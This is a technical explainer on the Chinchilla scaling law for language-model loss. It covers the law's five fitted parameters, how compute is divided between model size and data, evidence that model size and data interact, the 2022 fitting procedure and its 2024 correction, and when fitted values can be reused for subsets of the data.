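# The Chinchilla loss law and when its fitted parameters can be reused for subsets of training data

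## What does the law say, and what do its five numbers mean?

The Chinchilla loss law is a formula for predicting a language model's loss, or average prediction error, at the end of training. The prediction depends on the model's size and the amount of text it processes in training. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed the law in 2022, and it is named after Chinchilla, the model they built to test their conclusions. The largest models cost too much to train more than once, so it helps to predict their loss in advance. As *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, a researcher can fit the law to many small, cheap runs and then forecast the loss of a much larger run before paying for it. Fitting the law means finding five numbers that theory does not supply.

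### Loss, parameters and tokens

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages called WebText2, which contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

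The loss, L, measures how bad the model's predictions are. For a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is one half, and 2.30 when p is one tenth. The average over many tokens is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A loss of 2 nats means that the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens is about one in seven. Even a very good model can't be expected to reach a loss of zero, because many words could reasonably follow a phrase like "she ordered a", and the model can't determine which one the writer chose.

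Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls with scale as a power law. A quantity follows a power law in N when it is proportional to N^−α for some fixed exponent α, so doubling N always multiplies the quantity by 2^−α. In their fit the exponent for model size was 0.076, so each doubling of the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. Each doubling adds more parameters than the last but reduces the loss by less. The curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, which makes it tempting to extrapolate beyond the measured points.

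### The formula and where it came from

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, kept the power laws and put a floor under them:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues equate it with the entropy of natural text, meaning how unpredictable the text itself is. The finite-size term, A/N^α, is the loss added because even a perfectly trained transformer (the network design behind most large language models) falls short of the ideal predictor when it has only N parameters. The finite-data term, B/D^β, is the further loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. This three-way split follows a standard decomposition of error in statistical learning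 theory, but the values of the five numbers come from measurement.

The coefficients A and B set the size of the two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast the terms shrink as model size and training data grow. A coefficient means little without its exponent, because A is the value of the finite-size term for a model with only one parameter. That is why A is several hundred when real losses are near 2. Because the terms add, neither model size nor data can fully make up for a shortage of the other. The loss of a fixed-size model trained on more and more text approaches E + A/N^α but doesn't fall below it.

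Hoffmann and colleagues forecast loss to work out how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using extra compute mostly to enlarge the model. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers had largely taken this approach, training most of the largest models of the time on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of model size.

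The DeepMind researchers reopened the question by training over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Every run stayed within one epoch, a single pass over the data. They analysed the results in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths each and found the lowest loss that any of them reached at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, which gives the plots known as IsoFLOP curves. Third, they fitted the formula above to the final losses. All three analyses indicated that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion.

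DeepMind tested the advice about dividing the compute budget by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every evaluation, scoring 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. The comparison is good evidence for the advice but much weaker evidence for the five numbers, since many other sets of numbers would also have given the smaller model a lower predicted loss.

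### A worked example

The values used here are those of Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, who reconstructed 240 of the DeepMind runs from a published figure and fitted the formula again, after finding that the original estimates matched the data poorly. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training length the two reducible terms are

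A/N^α = 482.01 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 ≈ 0.0815

B/D^β = 2085.43 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 ≈ 0.0752

and the predicted loss is 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.97 nats. The table repeats the calculation for other choices of N and D.

| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Finite-size term | Finite-data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |
| 140 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0640 | 0.0752 | 1.956 |
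| 70 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0583 | 1.957 |
| 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 0.0640 | 0.0583 | 1.940 |
| 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 2.000 |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.1733 | 0.0316 | 2.022 |

Doubling the parameters cuts the finite-size term by 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts the finite-data term by 22%. Either way the loss falls by only about 0.017 nats, because E makes up 92% of the total and stays constant. Halving the finite-size term would take a model about seven times as large. Developers pay for improvements this small, so the formula is useful to them only if its parameters are accurate. An error of 0.02 in E would be larger than the gain from doubling the model.

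The 1.97 is also an extrapolation, since the fitted runs stopped near 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the DeepMind runs well when fitted to all of them. When fitted only to the smaller runs, it predicts the larger ones less well, and its predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the two sets grows.

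### Dividing a compute budget

When a model makes a prediction, it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more operations. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this estimate with a detailed count for six model sizes and found the two within about 10% of each other.

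With C fixed, a larger model leaves room for fewer tokens: D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula gives the loss as a function of N alone,

L = E + A·N^−α + B·(6N/C)^β

The middle term falls as N grows and the last one rises, so the loss is lowest somewhere in between. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero, and multiplying through by N, gives the condition for that lowest point:

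αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In words, the loss is lowest for a given amount of compute when one per cent more parameters and one per cent fewer tokens would lower the finite-size term by exactly as much as they raise the finite-data term. For Chinchilla, the two sides of the equation are 0.0283 and 0.0275, which is close to balance. For a model with Gopher's size and token count, they are 0.0175 and 0.0483, so moving compute from parameters to data would have lowered the loss.

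Solving the condition together with C = 6ND gives the compute-optimal model size and token count:

N_opt = G·(C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^b

where a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The model-size exponent a has the data exponent β in its numerator because, when β is large, the finite-data term shrinks quickly as data grows, and further compute then lowers the loss more if it goes into a larger model. With the re-estimated values, a is 0.513 and b is 0.487. At Chinchilla's compute, taken as 6ND, the optimum is about 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, very close to what DeepMind built.

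The optimal division of compute doesn't depend on E, and it depends on A and B only through their ratio. Two datasets could therefore have the same optimal division but quite different losses, so a matching optimum doesn't show that all five numbers match.

The same algebra explains the study's best-known result, the rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, show that the optimal ratio D/N is proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)). If α and β are nearly equal, the exponent is nearly zero and the ratio hardly changes with the compute budget, so a single figure works at every model size. With the re-estimated values, ten times the compute lowers the ratio by about 6%. The ratio was similarly stable in the projections from Hoffmann and colleagues' first analysis: 8 billion tokens for 400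 million parameters, 205 billion for 10 billion, and 21.2 trillion for one trillion.

The figure of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up fairly well. The formula as originally fitted implied about 70, which conflicted with the other two analyses and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself, but Besiroglu and colleagues' refit gives about 20. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that the published model sizes can be interpreted in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2%, and found a ratio near 20 under all three. The figure is still a rule of thumb, since Besiroglu and colleagues consider anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter compatible with the data for budgets of 10²⁶ FLOP or more.

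The rule also minimises loss for a given amount of training compute and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Developers who expect heavy use now train small models on far more tokens than the rule recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 tokens per parameter. The last row of the table uses these values. Compared with the Chinchilla row, it takes about 20% more training compute and its predicted loss is about 0.05 nats higher, but the model is roughly a ninth of the size and takes correspondingly less compute to run. The five numbers come from DeepMind's runs, and Meta trained on different text and split it into tokens differently, so the 2.022 in that row is not a forecast of the loss Meta measured.

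### Three kinds of new data

Those runs used text from MassiveText, a DeepMind collection. Hoffmann and colleagues took 45% of the training tokens from web pages, 30% from books, 10% from news, 10% from a filtered web crawl called C4, 4% from code on GitHub and 1% from Wikipedia. Someone who wants a forecast for other text may be in one of three different situations.

A random subset is a part of the collection chosen by chance, such as a tenth of the documents drawn by lot. It has less text than the whole collection but the same data distribution, meaning the source from which the text can be regarded as randomly drawn. D in the formula accounts for the smaller amount of text, provided the model does not train on the same text repeatedly, because the original law assumes that each training token is new.

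A selected subset is a part chosen by topic, source, date or quality, such as only the GitHub code or only the pages that pass a filter. Selecting it changes the distribution of the text as well as the amount. Some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. On test sets from the Pile, a public text collection, Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on GitHub code and 0.68 on one of the collections of books. There is no obvious reason why an E fitted to the full mixture should suit the code or the books alone.

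A new dataset comes from outside the collection and may not be text. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits the same formula to models of particle-physics data and obtains α ≈ 0.23 and β ≈ 0.06. With β this small, doubling the data removes only 4% of the finite-data term, compared with 22% in the worked example. The form of the law carried over to physics with different exponents, though this is an extreme change of data.

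Reuse means predicting the loss for new data while keeping some or all of the five numbers from an earlier fit. Which of them can we keep for a random subset, a selected subset and a new dataset? And how wrong will the forecast be if we keep a number that has changed?

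## Where does the formula come from, and do model size and data really act separately?

The Chinchilla formula, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, has no term that contains both N and D. Extra training text should therefore lower the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Reuse depends on this, because B and β can describe the dataset alone only if they don't change with model size. Hoffmann and colleagues justify the formula in an appendix, partly by proof and partly by assumption.

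### Splitting the loss into three parts

The derivation compares the expected losses of three predictors. The expected loss of a predictor f, written L(f), is its cross-entropy loss averaged over the whole data distribution, not just the training set.

The predictor with the lowest possible expected loss, f*, gives every token its true probability under the data distribution. Its expected loss is the entropy of the text.

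The best transformer of size N, written f_N, is the one whose N parameters give the lowest expected loss. Finding it would take unlimited text and perfect optimisation. Transformers with N parameters are only a small part of all possible predictors, so the expected loss of f_N can't be lower than that of f* and will normally be higher.

The trained model, f_N,D, is what a developer gets. The training program takes gradient steps (small adjustments to the parameters that reduce the loss) on D tokens, using each token once. The resulting model has a higher loss than f_N because a sample of D tokens is not the whole distribution, and because a single pass doesn't find the best fit to that sample.

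The loss of the trained model is then

L(f_N,D) = L(f*) + [L(f_N) − L(f*)] + [L(f_N,D) − L(f_N)]

This equation is an identity that holds for any three predictors, because the L(f*) and L(f_N) terms cancel. The formula's content comes from further claims about how each part depends on N and D.

| Part of the loss | Definition | What follows from the definition | What the formula assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
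| Irreducible loss | L(f*) | It is the same for every N and D | The fitted E equals it |
| Finite-size term | L(f_N) − L(f*) | It is never negative and doesn't depend on D | It shrinks towards zero as A/N^α |
| Finite-data term | L(f_N,D) − L(f_N) | It is never negative and may depend on both N and D | It doesn't depend on N, and shrinks towards zero as B/D^β |

Treating E as the entropy of the text assumes that large enough transformers can get arbitrarily close to f*. If transformers of every size fell short of f* by at least 0.1 nats, the fitted E would include that 0.1 and be higher than the entropy.

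The largest assumption is that the finite-data term doesn't depend on model size N. Both losses in the term's definition are for models of size N, so the definition alone doesn't justify dropping N. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that one pass over the data amounts to stopping a stochastic gradient method early. Theorists expect the convergence rate of such methods to be "dimension free", meaning that it doesn't worsen as the number of parameters grows. On this basis, the appendix introduces the formula with the words "hence we assume".

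The argument is suggestive but not conclusive. The standard results on dimension-free rates are for convex problems, where every local minimum is also a global one, and training a transformer is not a convex problem. Even in convex problems, the rate is multiplied by constants that could change with model size, such as the distance from the starting point to the best parameters. Textbook learning theory also gives a reason to expect N to matter, since a model that can represent more predictors generally needs more data to pick out the best one.

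Theory also gave a rough guide to the exponents. For networks with only two layers, approximation theory suggests a finite-size term proportional to 1/N^½. For stochastic gradient methods, the finite-data term can't in general shrink faster than 1/D^½, by a classical bound. The fitted exponents are well below ½. The DeepMind fit gave 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, and the later refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gave 0.35 and 0.37. Halving the finite-data term takes four times as much text if the exponent is ½, and about twelve times as much if it is 0.28.

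These low exponents don't contradict the theory, since the bound on data only rules out faster improvement and a large transformer is not a two-layer network. The theory makes a sum of power laws plausible but doesn't determine the exponents, which other theories try to explain from the structure of the data.

### The earlier formula, with N and D in one bracket

Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had combined model size and data differently:

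L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Their fit gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. They chose the form to meet three requirements. First, the formula should allow a change of tokenizer to rescale the whole loss by a constant factor. Second, it should reduce to a power law in N with unlimited data, and to a power law in D with an unlimited model. Third, for large D the loss should have a series expansion in whole powers of 1/D, because overfitting should depend on the statistical noise in the dataset, which shrinks as 1/D. They called this third requirement more speculative than the others and justified the form mainly by how well it fit the data.

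Because the outer exponent applies to the whole bracket, the value of extra text depends on the size of the model. With the fitted numbers, going from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.17 nats for a model with 100 million parameters and by 0.37 nats for one with 1 billion. A small model is limited mainly by its size, so more text helps it less. In the Chinchilla formula, with the refitted values used earlier, the same increase lowers the loss by 0.61 nats at every model size. The two sets of runs used different text and methods, so only the pattern across model sizes is comparable, not the amounts.

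D also means something different in the two formulas. For Kaplan and colleagues, it is the size of a fixed dataset. They trained on subsets of their text, some small enough for the model to go through many times, and stopped when the test loss stopped falling. For training with unlimited text, they used a sum of one term for model size and another for the number of training steps. That sum is closer to the Chinchilla setting, in which every token is new. So the 2020 paper is not evidence that N and D interact when a model sees each token once.

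### A test that needs no fitting

The Chinchilla formula makes a prediction that researchers can check by subtraction. For two data budgets D₁ and D₂,

L(N, D₁) − L(N, D₂) = B/D₁^β − B/D₂^β

When we subtract the formula's losses for two amounts of data at the same model size, E and the finite-size term cancel, so the predicted gap doesn't depend on N. If the measured gap changes with model size by more than the noise between runs, no values of the five fitted parameters can make the formula fit. The test doesn't depend on the power laws, since any formula that adds a function of N to a function of D predicts the same gap at every model size.

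In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to about 1,000 language models. They spaced model sizes and token counts by factors of √2 and compared the loss at each D with the loss at √2 times D. They measured loss in bits per character on a separate set of 30 million tokens. At each model size, the gap shrank as D grew, closely following a power law, which supports the shape B/D^β. But the gap also varied systematically with N.

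Their replacement, Farseer, keeps a power law in D but makes both its coefficient and its exponent functions of N, with nine fitted numbers in all. In the fitted law, the data exponent falls from about 0.42 for a model with 200 million parameters to about 0.21 for one with 6.4 billion. With the change in the coefficient included, going from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens lowers the loss by roughly 0.04 bits per character for the smaller model and 0.06 for the larger.

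Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta reanalysed 404 of the Farseer runs with a different method in *Skaling* (2026). They estimated the mixed derivative, ∂²L/∂N∂D, which measures how the benefit of extra text changes as the model grows. This derivative is exactly zero if the loss is a sum of separate terms in N and D. They found that it was non-zero across the whole grid of runs and mostly negative, which means that increasing N and D together usually lowers the loss by more than the sum of the gains from increasing each alone. The effect is easy to miss because the slope of the loss in one variable changes only slightly with the other.

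They propose a formula with one extra number, k:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. With k below 1, a given reduction in the bracket lowers the loss more when the bracket is already small. Extra text makes the bracket smaller, so a later increase in model size lowers the loss more, and a larger model likewise increases the benefit of extra text. Adding a separate term containing both N and D would be simpler, but its coefficient would have to be negative to match the observed direction, and the formula could then predict that a larger model does worse. Videau and colleagues obtained k of about 0.41 on the Farseer runs and 0.31 on 134 runs of their own.

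OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models, provides a check on different text. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained models from 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on 6 billion to 300 billion tokens. They fitted both formulas to the smaller models and tested them on the largest. The errors of the Chinchilla fit rose with D for small models and fell with D for large ones, again because extra text helped larger models more. They estimated k at 0.41, with a standard error of 0.03. They tried at least 15 settings of learning rate and batch size for every combination of N and D and kept the best result, so poor tuning at some sizes is unlikely to explain the interaction.

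Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest picture of a widening gap in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, a study of scarce text. They trained five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four budgets of 100 million to 400 million unique tokens. They let each model pass over its text many times and tuned the number of passes, the learning rate and the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) for each combination. Their formula, SoftQ, also puts N and data inside one bracket but has only five fitted numbers, the same number as the Chinchilla law. In the fitted SoftQ law, going from 100 million to 400 million unique tokens lowers the loss by 0.26 nats for the smallest model and 0.44 for the largest.

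Xu and colleagues then fitted the formulas without the 400-million-token runs and used them to predict those runs' losses. The Chinchilla prediction was 0.060 nats too low for the smallest model and 0.014 too high for the largest. Assuming a constant gap between the models would produce this pattern, because it overestimates how much the extra text helps the small model and underestimates how much it helps the large one. SoftQ has no more adjustable parameters than the Chinchilla formula, so extra flexibility doesn't explain its better fit. The result is weaker evidence against the original law, though, because that law assumes all tokens are new, and laws for repeated text are a separate subject.

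The table compares errors on runs that the researchers left out of the fits. RMSE, the root-mean-square error, measures the typical size of an error and gives large errors more weight. The percentages are average errors relative to the measured loss.

| Study and runs | Runs left out of the fit | Chinchilla form | Coupled form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Farseer | Larger and off-grid runs, up to 25.1 billion parameters | 2.68% | 0.50% (Farseer) |
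| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | Seven larger runs, up to 25 billion parameters | 2.46% | 2.31% (Skaling) |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | Three larger runs, 5.8 to 10.8 billion parameters | 5.17% | 0.70% (Skaling) |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 1.7-billion-parameter model | RMSE 0.0174 | RMSE 0.0056 (Skaling) |
| Xu and colleagues | Five models on 400 million unique tokens | RMSE 0.0311 | RMSE 0.0060 (SoftQ) |
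| Videau and colleagues, original DeepMind runs | Largest model, 16.2 billion parameters | 1.16% | 1.28% (Skaling) |

### How much the interaction matters

There is strong evidence that N and D interact, since several groups found it with different text, models and methods of analysis. The evidence for any particular replacement for the Chinchilla formula is weaker. When Videau and colleagues fitted the Farseer formula to the Farseer runs, its average error in predicting the loss of longer training runs was 4.13%, compared with 1.98% for the Chinchilla formula. They tried several fitting methods, including Farseer's own, but none helped substantially, possibly because the formula's nine parameters are hard to fit. The formula that Videau and colleagues proposed did barely better than Chinchilla on the largest Farseer runs.

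The studies also disagree about how the interaction affects the best split of a compute budget between model size and data. Li and colleagues conclude that the best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute. Videau and colleagues find that it falls when they use the same collection of runs, but the exponents they fit to their own runs imply that it rises. When fits to the Farseer runs are extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the Chinchilla fit gives a best ratio of about 380 tokens per parameter, while the coupled fit gives 20 to 40. Because the fits disagree this much, none of them can be relied on to predict the best ratio far beyond the runs it was fitted to.

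The simple formula works well inside the range of the fitted runs, where Videau and colleagues found average errors of 0.77% on the Farseer grid and 0.81% on their own. The errors were largest for small models trained on a lot of text and large models trained on very little. On the original DeepMind runs, k was 0.77, much closer to 1, and including it hardly improved the predictions, so the simple formula was a reasonable summary of the runs it was proposed for.

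This reply holds for rough forecasts, but an error of 0.8% is not negligible. On a loss of 2 nats, it is 0.016 nats, about as much as the formula predicts Chinchilla would gain from twice as many parameters. Avoiding lopsided combinations of N and D doesn't guarantee small errors either. In another test on the Farseer runs, Videau and colleagues grouped the runs by tokens per parameter and predicted the most expensive ones in each group from the cheaper ones. The Chinchilla formula did worst between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, the range that includes its own rule of thumb. Its average error there was 3.47%, against 0.88% for the coupled formula. A plain power law in compute, fitted separately at each ratio, had an error of 0.77%, so a developer who intends to keep the ratio fixed may not need a formula in N and D.

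It is not clear why N and D interact weakly in some collections of runs and strongly in others. Videau and colleagues point to the training recipe, since poorly chosen learning rates and batch sizes could hide an interaction. The data probably matter too, since k was between 0.77 and 0.90 in the part of the Farseer collection trained on code, compared with 0.41 to 0.45 in the main collection. Reusing fitted parameters on a different dataset may therefore be unreliable, because the strength of the interaction may differ between datasets and the Chinchilla formula has no parameter for it.

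### What B and β measure if the gap is not constant

If the value of extra text depends on model size, then B and β describe both the dataset and the range of model sizes in the fit. In the Chinchilla fit to Xu and colleagues' runs, increasing the unique tokens from 100 million to 400 million lowers the loss by 0.35 nats for every model. This is halfway between the SoftQ fit's estimates of 0.26 nats for the smallest model and 0.44 for the largest. Li and colleagues also interpret the constants as averages over the model sizes in the fit, which are most accurate near the middle of the range. By the same reasoning, A and α are averages over the token budgets.

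The averages can change substantially even when the training text does not. Videau and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to their full grid of runs, and then only to its low-compute edges, meaning the smallest models at all training lengths and all model sizes at the shortest lengths. The training text and recipe were the same, but α rose from 0.34 to 0.52, β from 0.31 to 0.36 and E from 1.75 to 2.16. The coefficient A reached the upper limit they had set, which may have distorted the other values. Fitting only the edges barely affected the coupled formula: β stayed at 0.63 and E rose from 1.14 to 1.18.

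Two datasets can therefore appear to have different values of B and β only because researchers trained different sizes of model on them. A fair comparison needs the same range of N and D on both. E needs similar care because its fitted value depends on the formula. Allowing an interaction between N and D lowered E from 1.42 to 1.03 on the OpenEuroLLM runs, and from 1.91 to 1.85 on DeepMind's. Videau and colleagues explain that a change in k can offset a change in E, because none of their runs is large enough to show where the loss levels off.

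The Chinchilla formula tends to give too low a loss when a large model is trained on a small subset of a dataset. In the scarce-text experiments, for example, it gives 3.27 nats for the 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 million unique tokens, while the measured loss was about 3.34. The formula was off by this much even though that run was among those used to fit it.

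## How are the five numbers fitted to training runs?

The fitted values of E, A, α, B and β depend on the fitting procedure as well as on the runs. In the original Chinchilla study, a mistake in the fitting code moved the implied ratio of training tokens to model parameters from about 20 to about 70. Two datasets can therefore appear to follow different laws only because two teams used different fitting procedures.

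### The 2022 procedure

Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the five numbers that bring the formula's predictions closest to the measured losses. Someone with a table of training runs could repeat their procedure as follows.

1. For each run i, record the number of parameters N_i, the number of training tokens D_i and the final loss L_i.
2. Write the coefficients as exponentials, E = exp(e), A = exp(a) and B = exp(b). The predicted log-loss of run i is then log L̂_i = log[exp(e) + exp(a − α log N_i) + exp(b − β log D_i)], a form known as log-sum-exp.
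3. Compute the residual r_i = log L̂_i − log L_i and its Huber loss, which is r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise, with δ = 0.001.
4. Add up the Huber losses of all the runs. Minimise the sum over e, a, b, α and β with the L-BFGS algorithm, starting once from every combination of α and β in {0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2}, e in {−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1}, and a and b in {0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25}. That makes 4,500 starting points.
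5. Keep the solution with the lowest sum and convert e, a and b back to E, A and B.
6. Repeat the fit on 100 random samples, each containing 80% of the runs, and take the 10th and 90th percentiles of the results as an interval.

Lowercase a and b here are the logarithms of A and B, not the exponents β/(α+β) and α/(α+β) that determine how compute is divided.

The procedure uses final losses because a high learning rate raises the losses measured earlier in a run. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind lowered it tenfold over each run, on a schedule timed to end with the run. Halfway through a long run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than if the schedule had ended there. A fit to these intermediate losses underestimates how well models do with less data. Hoffmann and colleagues think this contributed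 to Kaplan and colleagues' earlier advice to use extra compute mostly to make models larger.

Fitting the logarithms of E, A and B keeps the coefficients positive and lets the search cover a wide range, since adding 5 to a, the logarithm of A, multiplies A by about 148. Taking the logarithm of the loss makes the errors proportional, so a 1% error counts the same for a small model with a loss of 4 as for a large one with a loss of 2.

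The Huber loss limits the influence of outlying runs. Squared error would penalise a miss of 10% a hundred times as heavily as a miss of 1%. The Huber loss with δ = 0.001 penalises it only about ten times as heavily, because its penalty grows linearly once a miss exceeds 0.1%. Hoffmann and colleagues found that larger values of δ made the formula fit the low-compute runs too closely and predict larger held-out runs badly, while smaller values made no difference.

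L-BFGS lowers the objective step by step, using recent gradients to estimate the curvature, and stops at the first local minimum it reaches. The objective can have several local minima, which is why the fit uses a grid of 4,500 starting points. The best starting point was inside the grid. If it had been on the edge, that would have been a reason to search further out.

The last step is a form of bootstrapping, which estimates how much the results would change with a different set of runs. Standard bootstrapping samples runs with replacement until the sample is as large as the original set. If the 80% samples were drawn without replacement, the intervals would be about half as wide as they should be, because each sample shares so many runs with the full set.

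### The 2024 replication

Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI took the training-run data for their refit from a scatter plot in the DeepMind paper. Each circle's position gives a model's size and training compute, and its colour gives the loss. The PDF stores the plot as drawing instructions, so the team could extract the coordinates and colours with a program. The colour scale has 256 shades, which limits the precision of each loss to about 0.01.

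They recovered 245 runs and excluded the five with the fewest training tokens per parameter (under 0.4), which had losses up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. They then applied the published objective and grid to the other 240 runs, and resampled those runs 4,000 times to estimate standard errors.

| Number | 2022 fit, as printed | 2022 fit, unrounded | 2024 refit | Standard error of refit |
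|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| β/(α+β) | 0.46 | 0.456 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The 2022 paper gave no standard errors for the five numbers. Individually, E and β differ significantly between the fits, but A, B and α do not.

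Part of the misfit came from rounding. The printed paper rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28, and D is so large that small changes in its exponent matter. At 100 billion tokens, the rounding multiplies the finite-data term by (10¹¹)^0.0049, or about 1.13. This raises the predicted loss by about 0.04 nats, more than twice the reduction Chinchilla would get from doubling its parameters. To keep the term accurate to 1% at this scale, β has to be accurate to 0.0004. Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded values in comments in the paper's source file, and using them removed most of the misfit.

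The rest came from the optimizer. DeepMind's code averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them. The average and the sum have their minimum in the same place, but with 400 runs the average is 400 times smaller, and optimizers stop when the change in the objective, or its slope, falls below a fixed threshold. With δ = 0.001, a run that the formula misses by 1% has a Huber loss of only about 0.00001. The averaged objective was so small that L-BFGS stopped before reaching the minimum, as Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the study's lead authors, has confirmed.

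The fitted values can depend on where the optimization starts. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, fitted the reconstructed runs starting only from the published 2022 values. They got almost the same values back, although starting from the full grid of points gave a lower fitting loss.

Early stopping also explains why the published intervals were so narrow. If the optimizer hardly moves from its starting point, every resampled set of runs gives nearly the same estimates. The 2022 study reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for β/(α+β), whereas the refit has an 80% interval about 0.05 wide. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 runs.

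Within the range of the runs, the unrounded 2022 values and the refitted ones give similar predictions. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, they predict 2.355 and 2.372 nats. For Chinchilla, which is well outside the range, they predict 1.921 and 1.974. With the 2022 values, the irreducible loss is lower and the finite-data term shrinks more slowly, so more of the predicted loss is due to a shortage of data. As a result, the optimal number of tokens per parameter is much higher.

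Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement with their other two methods to a slight curvature in the relation between compute and the best model size, combined with the low weight that the Huber loss gave to runs that used less compute. The refit removes the disagreement without needing this explanation, which suggests that the disagreement was mostly numerical error.

By 2024, other researchers had reused the faulty values. Besiroglu and colleagues list a study of the cost of running models after training, a study of the carbon footprint of training, the sizing of TeenyTinyLlama, a small open model, and several of Epoch's own analyses.

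The refit has weaknesses too, since its data were extracted from a figure. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (2024), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, describes a second extraction, which showed that the refit had misplaced some labels on the model-size axis. Correcting them raised A by about 7% and left E, α and β unchanged to two decimal places. Including the five discarded runs has a larger effect, raising β to 0.452 (standard error 0.054) and the best ratio to 25.6 tokens per parameter.

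Readers of most scaling-law papers could not find such errors. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer surveyed 51 papers, of which 23 did not describe how the fit was optimised and only 19 came with analysis code.

### Fitting parabolas to IsoFLOP curves

Many developers avoid the five-number fit and use the IsoFLOP method from the same 2022 study. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, count DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft among its users. At each compute budget, a team fits a parabola to the final losses of models of different sizes:

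L = p(log N)² + q log N + r

The lowest point of the parabola, at log N = −q/(2p), estimates the best model size for that budget. Fitting a straight line to these estimates against compute C, on logarithmic axes, gives the best size at any budget. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best size grows as C^0.49.

Every step has an exact solution, so there is no risk of an optimizer stopping early or settling in the wrong local minimum. But the method gives only the ratio of α to β, not E, A or B, so although it can help divide a compute budget between N and D, it can't predict the resulting loss.

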